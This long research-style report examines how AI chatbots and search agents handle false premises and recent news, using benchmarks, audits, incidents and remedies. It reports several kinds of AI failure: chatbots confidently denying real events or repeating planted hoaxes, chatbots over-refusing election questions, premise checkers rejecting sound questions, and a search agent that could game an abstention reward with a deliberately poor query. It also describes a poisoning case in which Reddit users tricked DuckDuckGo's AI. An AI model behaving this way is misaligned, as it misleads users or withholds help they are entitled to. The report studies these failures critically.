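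If deference does begin with the query, a simple partial remedy is to leave doubtful details out of the search. For example, a user might ask who replaced the transport minister after she resigned on Tuesday, when the education minister actually resigned. A search for "new transport minister" may turn up an old appointment or a new deputy, while "minister resigns Tuesday" should find the right event.

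The researchers call the false-premise results suggestive and warn against reading them as error rates for everyday use. They used only one method of altering questions, in one language. Real users' mistakes may be easier to spot than alterations designed to be subtle, or harder if many websites repeat the same mistake. The instructions that developers give their chatbots may also contribute to the differences between models, but the researchers could not isolate this effect.

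### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and nobody seems to have repeated the false-premise test on the newer ones. The closest later test is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation company Forum AI. In May 2026, the researchers gave four models with web search 3,135 prompts about political news, told the models to say when they were uncertain, and had an AI judge check each factual claim in the free-form replies.

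| Model | Replies with at least one false claim | Average share of false claims per reply | Claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 0.85% | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% | 19.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models in the false-premise test, and Grok 4 had the highest. In this test, GPT-5.5 had the smallest share of replies with a false claim, and Grok 4's successor had the largest. The tests measure different things, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 handles false premises well, but it does make the February ranking a poor guide to which company's chatbot to trust now.

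The judge may have favoured GPT-5.5, because it ran partly on that model and could make the same factual errors. It also labelled claims false too often. The human experts agreed only moderately. Claude and Grok made more claims per reply, which gave them more chances to include a false one.

The choice of search tool can matter as much as the model. In *LiveNewsBench*, GPT-5.2 answered 90% of the questions correctly with OpenAI's own search tool and 74% with Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% with Anthropic's tool and 82% with the researchers'. The researchers could only speculate about the reasons. The figures show that one model can perform very differently in two products, but they don't rank the tools fairly because the researchers did not control how many searches the companies' tools made.

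*NewsBench* doesn't score the handling of false premises separately. Its standard for political neutrality requires a model to correct loaded premises without overcorrecting, but this is one of several rules behind a single pass mark, which the models met in 70–83% of replies. For factual claims, Wilde and colleagues told their expert raters to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and otherwise to mark it true. An unsupported answer, such as an invented date for a minister's resignation, could therefore count as true if no source contradicted it.

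## Audits and reported incidents

Journalists reported two opposite failures by commercial AI search products in the first half of 2026. In January, two chatbots denied an event that had just happened, and in June a search engine's AI feature confirmed an event that never happened. These cases don't show how common such failures are. Fact-checkers and news organisations have tried to measure their frequency with audits, in which they ask several chatbots a set of questions and grade the free-form replies.

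### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the technology magazine WIRED, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. The AI search engine Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake, and that accurate reports were already online when Barrett asked.

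Both replies were flat denials, though Perplexity's read like a correction of the premise. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) calls Perplexity's reply technically accurate because it mentions late 2025. That seems too generous, since the date applies only to the claim that Maduro is still president, and the statement that there has been no invasion is undated.

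A denial like this can have at least three causes:

- **The chatbot did not search.** It answered from training, which ended before the event.
- **It searched and found nothing.** The reports were missing from its index, or its queries missed them.
- **It found reports and did not believe them.** They conflicted with what it had learned in training, so it treated them as rumour or fiction.

WIRED attributed the errors to the September 2024 training cutoff of the version of ChatGPT it used. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed, because when they asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT decides inconsistently whether to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, and AI companies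 use automatic systems to decide which questions need it, but don't disclose how those systems work.

This explanation is plausible, but the second test is weak evidence for it. Marcus found that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem within a couple of hours, so ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January may have come from a fix for this one event.

Perplexity gave WIRED a different explanation. It said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, which could have led to an answer from old data. That doesn't settle which of the three causes applied, because a process with less computing power might skip the search or run a shallow one that returns old pages.

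A possible example of the second cause followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot responded that it had tried to search for the latest information on Trump and "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt on him today". If the screenshot is genuine, the response was an honest abstention, but it lacked a warning that very recent news might not have appeared yet. People who shared the screenshot accused Meta of censorship.

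The third cause is harder to show from outside, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports a possible case. It asked Grok whether the British prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the country. Grok correctly answered no, but invented a quotation from Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article on the claim, Grok dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. If Grok had read the article, it probably overrode part of it with older information from its training.

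The causes matter because they leave the chatbot with different evidence. Denying that the raid happened is at least a reasonable guess after a thorough search finds nothing, but a chatbot that hasn't searched has gained no evidence that it didn't happen.

### The president who did not die of rabies

In June 2026, someone asked the search engine DuckDuckGo "when did trump die of rabies". Its AI feature, Search Assist, answered that President Trump had reportedly died on 7 June. It added that Vice President JD Vance had also died, and described unconventional treatments recommended by Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

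AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited two sources in its answer, a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Users of the Reddit group r/poisonai had invented the story on purpose, and WKNA49 then published it as news. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it corrected the result.

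According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist writes a brief answer from web pages and links to one or two of them. In this case, the whole story came from one planted page, but the second link made the answer look confirmed.

A retrieved page did state the false answer, so it was not unsupported in the strict sense. But Search Assist did not account for the lack of reports elsewhere. If the president had died on 7 June, every major news organisation would have reported it long before the false answer came to light on 25 June. The absence of such reports was nearly conclusive, and far stronger evidence than an article on an obscure site. An AI feature that summarises one or two matching pages does not consider what other pages leave out.

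The question's wording made things worse, because the words "Trump", "die" and "rabies" together match the hoax better than they match anything else on the web.

A model that relied on its training would have been right about Trump but wrong about Maduro, and one that accepted any matching page would have done the reverse. Making a chatbot rely more or less on search results in general would therefore correct one error at the risk of the other. A better guide is how the amount of independent coverage compares with what one would expect if the claim were true.

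### What single incidents can show

The two cases show that these failures can happen in products open to the public. The rabies answer also shows that one false page can be enough to cause a failure. But incident reports don't include the total number of conversations, so they can't be used to calculate how often failures happen. If a chatbot denies a real event in one conversation out of 1,000, and 100,000 people ask it about a military raid, it will produce about 100 denials. Any of those could become a news story, while the other 99,900 or so replies would go unreported.

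News coverage also favours spectacular errors about famous people. If a chatbot invents a resignation date for a junior minister in a small country, probably nobody will notice. Such errors may be more common than errors about famous people, because a search about an obscure person is more likely to miss the event and less likely to return a page that contradicts the premise.

Repeating a question after the story breaks doesn't reveal the original failure rate either, because companies fix the answers that journalists complain about. DuckDuckGo and, apparently, OpenAI did this, and Microsoft's Bing stopped generating summaries for the failed queries reporters had shown the company. An audit avoids these problems if the researchers choose the questions in advance, count good replies as well as bad ones, and collect all the replies before contacting the companies.

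### How often chatbots decline to answer

In 2024, chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, often because of policy rather than a lack of evidence. Before the British general election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often refrained from answering questions about the election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them and was right 78% of the time. A chatbot that refuses every question about an election avoids false claims, but users learn nothing about the evidence from its refusal.

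The Tow Center tested what chatbots do when they fail to find something that exists. In February 2025, its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review the next month, reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

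ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined 104 times, according to TechSpot, more often than it answered. Copilot was completely right on 8% of all its queries and completely wrong on 33%, compared with 28% and 57% for ChatGPT. With no penalty for wrong answers, ChatGPT was clearly better. If a completely right answer adds one point and a completely wrong answer subtracts one, Copilot scores slightly higher, at −25 points per 100 queries against −29 for ChatGPT.

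The paid versions in this test, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined to answer less often. The researchers ran each query once and didn't claim that the queries were typical of what users ask. All these products have changed since, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run the longest series of audits. In each round, it takes about ten false claims from the news and asks about each in three ways. Euronews (2025) describes these as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malicious" one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each round tests 10 or 11 chatbots, which produces 300 or 330 replies. NewsGuard sorts these by whether they repeat the claim, decline to answer, or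 debunk it.

The table shows four rounds, in percentages. The last column gives the share of false claims among the replies that did answer.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked | False, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported that the average share of chatbot replies repeating a false claim had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. It announced this as a doubling of the "fail rate", but it normally counts refusals as failures too, and by that definition the rate had fallen from 49% to 35%. The chatbots no longer declined to answer, so they both debunked and repeated more false claims than a year earlier.

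Whether the 2025 results are better than those from 2024 depends on how much worse a false claim is than no answer. If a debunk adds one point and a false claim subtracts one, the two years are about equal, with 33 points per 100 replies in 2024 and 30 in 2025. If false claims subtract nothing, 2025 is better by 14 points, but if each subtracts three, 2025 is worse by 37.

Monthly results also vary too much for two months to establish a trend. Counting refusals as failures, the failure rate was 24% in May 2025, 40% in June, 25% in July and 35% in August. The May claims came from Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in just over 28% of replies that month, which is lower than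 in August 2025 but higher than in July.

Figures for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each is based on 30 replies about ten claims. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of replies, Gemini in 17%, and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. The difference between Claude and Gemini is two replies, but the gap between them and Inflection's chatbot is too large to dismiss as chance.

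NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) links web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable sites, to the disappearance of refusals. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that AI companies both added search and updated their chatbots to decline fewer questions that year. On OverSearchQA, search alone reduced abstention by only a few percentage points, so most of the 31-point drop in refusals probably came from the companies' decision to make chatbots answer more.

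### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search engines in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, as in "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, as in "Why did this happen?" In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six most-used chatbots in the United States, and NPR put them to four search engines.

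On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot given this question corrected the premise, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

A reply counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did only some of these was "muddled". NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the claim at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

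This standard favours the search engines. A results page passes if it has no relevant links, or if it has one accurate link among nine false ones, even though a user could easily click on a false one. The chatbots' real advantage may therefore be larger than measured. On the other hand, chatbots can confidently present a false story as true, which a list of links doesn't do.

The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than both, challenging false stories less often than the links below them did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These results make the rabies answer look less like an isolated error, although the test didn't include that story. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" replies offered useful context and links.

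When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video that used the magazine's name. Meta AI did say that it couldn't find confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government, but not until its sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have believed the story. By contrast, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

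### Before and after a fact check exists

Some of the false stories in NPR's test were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to refute them. In a harder test that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards.

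Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models that made similar mistakes, so 39 is not a count of wrong replies. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or videos, such as a fake image of a window on a Ryanair plane. These entries test whether a model can identify an image more than whether it notices an unsupported premise in a question.

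Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected its answer once the fact check was online. Several other replies also improved, and some of them cited Full Fact. But five of the six errors recorded after publication had also appeared before it, including the claim that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real.

Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. The first objection is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini versions were from an older generation. The retest is less convincing. Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks were already online, so it can't show how the website would have answered on the day the claims appeared.

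NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that chatbots did better that month because there was less breaking news, so fact-checkers had kept up. In June, the war between Israel and Iran had produced false claims faster than fact-checkers could refute them.

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe the false claim that chatbots repeated most in June 2025. Social media posts said that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane, and six said yes. The tracking company and the airline denied the claim, but The Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had published it. A chatbot that relied on established newspapers would therefore have been wrong even though its sources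 supported its answer. It could have attributed the claim to the newspapers and checked for a response from the airline, which had posted a denial on its website.

### Wording, versions and scoring

The audits' headline figures average the results from different kinds of question. A third of NewsGuard's questions are deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, which few ordinary users make. NPR left these out. Full Fact asked only neutral questions, and chatbots still made errors. NPR and NewsGuard could measure the effect of a false premise by comparing the replies to neutral and leading questions about the same claim. That comparison would be more useful than either average.

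The choice of chatbots alone could also make NPR's results look better than NewsGuard's. NPR tested the six most popular, while NewsGuard includes less popular ones such as Inflection's. In NewsGuard's August 2025 round, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI, all of which NPR also tested, repeated false claims 29% of the time on average, compared with 35% for all ten chatbots.

Two audits of voting information from chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 show how scoring affects the error rate. The Dewey Square Group conducted one for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, as NPR's Katie McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of replies from seven chatbots to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info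 and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also counted incomplete replies, and found that 29% of replies to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated.

Most of the difference between the two audits disappears when the same categories are compared. In ISD's audit, 16% of replies were only incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The outdated and inaccurate replies add up to 12%, slightly less than the other audit's 13.9%. ISD also chose states where voting rules had recently changed or might soon change, which should make outdated answers more likely.

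Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that of the chatbot answers about elections in Forum AI's tests, nearly 36% contained a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

In the Dewey Square Group's audit, the error rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. In one case, Claude gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it found comparable results on the web version. OpenAI made a similar objection to Full Fact's test. Researchers use developer interfaces to ask many questions easily, but the results apply to ordinary users only if someone checks them in the consumer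 product, as the nonprofit did.

Searches could find relevant material for most of the questions in these audits. The questions about voting had true answers on official websites, and NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact chose false claims that were already circulating. The audits barely cover questions about events that nobody has reported, invented or denied, such as those a user might ask after misremembering which minister resigned. One of Full Fact's examples comes close. Asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a version of Gemini correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited fake news articles as evidence.

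## Attempts to change the behaviour

The simplest remedy for unsupported answers is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. On OverSearchQA, a four-sentence prompt doing this raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%. Researchers have also tried adding documents, checking premises before answering, keeping a record of the evidence and retraining the model. Most of these remedies also make the model more likely to reject questions whose premises are sound.

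### Instructions, examples and a self-check

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tried four remedies on six models, none of which required training:

- **Instruction.** The prompt warned that the question might be unanswerable. In that case, the model was to explain why and reply "I don't know".
- **Examples.** The same prompt came with five sample questions and replies. Two were answerable, such as the capital of France. The others asked for the American president in 2050, the capital of the moon, and the weather in an unnamed place.
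- **Self-check.** Before answering, the model classified the question as answerable or not. The prompt warned it not to abstain just because a question was difficult.
- **Added documents.** The researchers put ten short articles per question into the Wikipedia copy, each explaining why the information was unavailable.

The table gives averages over the six models. The last column is the measure of cost used earlier, in tokens per correct response.

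| Remedy | Correct abstention (%) | Correct answers (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 71.4 | 733 |
| Instruction | 60.2 | 69.9 | 555 |
| Examples | 63.4 | 69.6 | 584 |
| Self-check | 61.5 | 69.9 | 664 |
| Added documents | 53.8 | 70.9 | 736 |

The three prompts made models more cautious and cheaper to run, but whether they help overall depends on what share of questions are unanswerable. With the examples, models scored 13.2 points higher on unanswerable questions and 1.8 points lower on answerable ones. If all errors are equally bad, the examples help overall when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable, and the instruction alone helps when more than about 13% are. Both thresholds are lower if an unsupported answer does more harm than a missing one.

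The best prompt also varied by model. Qwen3-235B abstained correctly on 68.8% of unanswerable questions with the instruction and 59.9% with the examples, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 53.2% with the instruction and 67.1% with the examples. The instruction lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points, but the self-check did not reduce it.

The examples may work better on this benchmark than they would elsewhere, because the three unanswerable ones match its three kinds of unanswerable question. They also teach the model to say "I don't know", which is slightly odd when it knows the premise is false. A model that knows the moon has no capital should just say so, and an agent with proof that a minister is still in office should correct a user who assumes the minister has left.

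The self-check has a different weakness when the question is about recent news. Its prompt contains the question and an instruction to treat a question as answerable if a search could address it, but no search results. "When did the minister resign?" therefore passes the check whether or not she resigned. An agent would need to repeat the check after searching.

### Why the added documents helped least

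GPT-4o-mini wrote the added articles in the style of an encyclopedia, at about 100 words each. Each article stressed one of ten reasons for missing information, such as legal restrictions, patchy records or a lack of scientific consensus.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small gain, neither of which they tested. The articles may have ranked too low to appear in the search results, which contained only three passages per search, or the many ordinary documents that seemed to support an answer may have outweighed them. The researchers had also told GPT-4o-mini not to quote the question, which may have made the articles harder to find.

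The content may also have been a problem. An article about gaps in the data on tiger eggs doesn't state that tigers don't lay eggs and, if anything, supports the false premise.

A message from the search tool avoids the ranking problem, because the model always receives it. Such a message worked far better in Chandradevan and colleagues' test, but the two tests used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A search company could easily add a message, while filling the web with invented articles would do harm. Half of the invented articles were misleading by design, because the researchers also wrote them for the answerable questions.

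### Checking premises before answering

Many later systems follow Kim and colleagues' 2021 approach, using a language model to list a question's presuppositions, fact-check each one and reply based on the results.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested whether such methods harm ordinary question answering. They compared the methods with just asking the model the question. They also tried prompts that tell a model to look for false premises, automatically tuned prompts and extra training. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and four small open-weight models.

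The questions came from four datasets, each with both true and false premises:

- **(QA)²** contains real search-engine queries.
- **CREPE** contains questions from a Reddit group where people ask for simple explanations.
- **Syn-QA²** contains artificial pairs of questions, made by swapping names in facts from the database Wikidata.
- **Cancer-Myth** contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked.

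Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. When the premise was false, a 5 meant the reply clearly identified and explained the mistake. When the premise was true, a 5 meant the reply didn't try to correct it, and a 1 meant it did.

In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on true ones. To see which effect matters more in practice, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that about 13% had a false premise. When they weighted the scores to match that rate, simply asking the question was the best method. A prompt that made the model first decide whether the question contained a false premise was the worst on all four datasets.

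The weighting makes it hard for any method to beat simply asking the model the question. A model that never questioned a premise would score 5 on sound questions and 1 on questions with false premises, for a weighted average of about 4.5. A method that handled every false premise perfectly would need at least 4.4 on sound questions to match it. The scale also measures only whether a reply makes an unwarranted correction, not whether the answer is right. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that these methods annoy people with sound questions than that they make answers less accurate.

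The estimate of 13% comes from only 100 labelled questions, so the true share of questions with false premises could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. It may be higher in fields such as medicine, where users know less. The estimate is close to the break-even point for the OverSearchQA prompts, though that benchmark also counts two other kinds of unanswerable question.

### The fact-checker as the weak point

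To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the fact-checkers correct lists of presuppositions and asked whether each was true. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Fact-checker | Cancer-Myth: false ones rejected | Cancer-Myth: true ones accepted | Syn-QA²: false ones rejected | Syn-QA²: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96 | 31 | 94 | 76 |
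| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93 | 33 | 92 | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | 94 | 42 | 95 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B, no documents | 97 | 22 | 96 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all passages | 100 | 7 | 97 | 9 |

These checkers catch nearly all false premises largely because they reject nearly everything. Qwen2.5-7B rejected every false premise about cancer, but it also rejected 93% of the true ones. Four relevant passages helped Llama-3-8B, but with every available passage it rejected more true premises than with none. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help Gemini. With web search, it accepted 31% of the true premises about cancer without reasoning and 21% with it.

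The researchers conclude that the checkers reject what they can't prove. Their only verdicts are "true" and "false", so they mistakenly treat an unsupported premise as false. A third verdict, "not verified", like the wording Kim and colleagues chose, would let the agent search further or mention its doubt without correcting the user. The results of Min and colleagues suggest that models would sometimes misuse this verdict too.

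A checker is more likely to wrongly reject a question that has several presuppositions. If it accepts each true premise 76% of the time, as Gemini did on Syn-QA², and its errors are independent, it would pass a question with three true presuppositions only 44% of the time. A question like "When did the press find out that the minister had resigned?" could easily have three.

### How many alarms are false

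Even a much better checker produces mostly false alarms when false premises are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have a false premise. A checker that catches 80% of these 50 questions raises 40 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound questions, it raises 95 false alarms, about 70% of the total of 135.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of false premises and for Gemini 3 Flash with web search, assuming one premise per question. Each figure is the percentage of alarms that are false.

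| Checker | 5% false premises | 13% false premises | 50% false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 70 | 46 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on Syn-QA² | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth | 93 | 83 | 42 |

The example checker looks very good in the last column, which resembles a balanced benchmark. Its developers might release it without realising that in a product where only 5% of questions have false premises, most of its corrections would be wrong. For at least half of them to be right, the developers would have to cut the rate at which it flags sound questions from 10% to about 4%.

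An agent can still respond to an unreliable alarm by checking again. A second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones. Only 23% of the confirmed alarms would be wrong, but the agent would catch 64% of false premises instead of 80%. Two checks that use the same search index will share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Searching for dated evidence that the minister is still in office would be a better second check than asking the same model again.

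The harm done by a false alarm also depends on how the agent words its reply. If the user's premise was true, "She has not resigned" misleads them, while "I couldn't confirm that she resigned" only disappoints them.

### Recording what has support

An agent may also fail because it loses track of which parts of its answer it has established. Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, describe a system that keeps a running record. Consider again the question "Where did the successor of the minister who resigned last week go to university?" The system would handle it as follows:

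1. **List what the question needs.** The model splits it into smaller questions, such as whether a minister resigned last week, who succeeded her and where that person studied.
2. **Search for each part.** The search tool returns five documents per smaller question.
3. **Label each document.** The model marks it as supportive, contextual (useful background) or irrelevant. It also writes a summary, extracts anything useful and states its confidence in the label.
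4. **Pool the results.** The system keeps the irrelevant documents in the record too, so that the model can avoid repeating searches that led nowhere.
5. **Look for gaps.** The model compares the record with the original question and notes any part that lacks support and any conflict between sources.
6. **Search again or stop.** The model writes a new query aimed at the gaps. It answers as soon as the evidence is sufficient. If it reaches the limit of five rounds, key parts still lack support and new searches bring mostly irrelevant documents, it abstains.

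For the question about the successor, the record might look like this after the last round:

| What the question needs | What the agent found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A minister resigned last week | No report | No support |
| The name of her successor | An article about a new deputy minister | Background only |
| The successor's university | Nothing, because the name is missing | Waiting for the name |

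The agent can then reply, "I found no report that a minister resigned last week, so I can't identify a successor." With this reply, the user knows which assumption to check. Without the first row, the agent might mistake the new deputy for the successor and name the deputy's university.

The system would need two changes to handle false premises well. Dong and colleagues illustrate its first step by splitting a question about Shakespeare into his contributions to literature and his influence on English drama. These are topics rather than premises, so a developer would have to ask for premises explicitly. The developer would also have to add a label for documents that contradict the question. For example, a report of the minister speaking in parliament this morning would not fit under support, background or irrelevant.

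In tests with GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 questions from each of five benchmarks, the record helped the system find answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, the system answered 60.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for the best rival method and 41.9% for a single search. On another such benchmark, discarding the irrelevant documents cut accuracy from 65.1% to 60.6%, so keeping a record of failed searches seems to help. A sixth round of searching brought almost no further improvement.

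These scores count only correct answers. They are good evidence for keeping a record, but they don't show whether the system abstains at the right time.

### Training models to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that training models only on right answers can make them much less willing to abstain, and the *EchoSpec* experiment confirmed this for a search agent in 2026. Two methods from 2026 try to make models more willing to abstain, but neither trains a model to search the web.

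In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to choose between answering, asking the user and abstaining. The model should ask when the user could supply the missing detail, and abstain when no clarification would help. In one example, an employee with fourteen months' service asks about redundancy pay. The system finds a rule that grants it after two years and says yes without asking how long the employee has worked there.

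Baidya trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on 9,000 examples labelled with the right choice, then tested it on 5,218 others. The trained model abstained on 58.1% of the questions where it should have, compared with 13.3% for an untrained system. The rate of hallucinated answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%. Better retrieval without training had raised that rate to 51.7%, perhaps because it supplied more plausible-looking material.

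Baidya goes too far in concluding that changes made without training can't produce this behaviour. All three untrained systems in the study abstained too rarely, but the OverSearchQA prompts worked on six other models, and Mohammadi's single added sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims in a small pilot. Training may still be more dependable, especially for a small model.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a stage before the usual training in mathematics. They taught models to compare two written solutions to a problem and decide which was more trustworthy. They hoped that a model that could recognise poor reasoning would also notice it in its own work. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the extra stage raised the average mathematics score by 2.2 points over the usual training. It also raised the score by 5.6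 points on AbstentionBench, which penalises a model both for answering when it should abstain and for abstaining when it should answer.

The researchers say that the usual training weakens abstention, but their results are mixed. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited abstention, but rose from 54.2 to 60.8 when it did not.

### The risk of abstaining too often

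A model can learn to abstain too readily, which can be hard to detect on a benchmark with many unanswerable questions. Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to compare solutions. When the prompt invited abstention, the model abstained on 63.7% of the unanswerable questions, and 88% of its abstentions were correct. These figures imply that nearly half of the questions were unanswerable and that the model wrongly abstained on about 8% of the answerable ones.

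If the model behaved the same way where only 5% of questions were unanswerable, about 69% of its abstentions would be wrong. Training can thus lead to the same false-alarm problem as premise checkers. A developer who trains on an even mixture of sound and unsound questions should also test on a realistic mixture.

Rewarding a search agent for abstaining carries another risk. If the reward depends on whether the agent's own results contained the answer, the agent can earn it by running one poor query that finds nothing. A trainer could avoid this by asking each question twice, once with the evidence available and once with it deleted, as researchers have done in tests. The agent would earn the reward for abstaining only when the evidence was missing, so it would have to search well enough to tell the two cases apart.

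### What developers tell their models

Developers also write standing instructions for events after the training cutoff. The prompt Anthropic adopted on 9 November 2026, published in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge. When asked about matters such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. The rule described earlier, against confirming or denying claims about later events without a search, also applies.

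If a user with search switched off asks when a minister resigned, Claude might reply under these rules, "She was still minister in May 2026, but without a web search I can't tell whether she has resigned since." This reply neither invents a date nor denies that she resigned.

Anthropic goes further in its September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, telling the model to flag any name, figure or other fact it gives but can't verify, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. In this report's terms, the model should hedge when it has some evidence and abstain when it has none. The November prompt for Opus 5 has a more general rule about admitting uncertainty but doesn't explicitly ban guessing.

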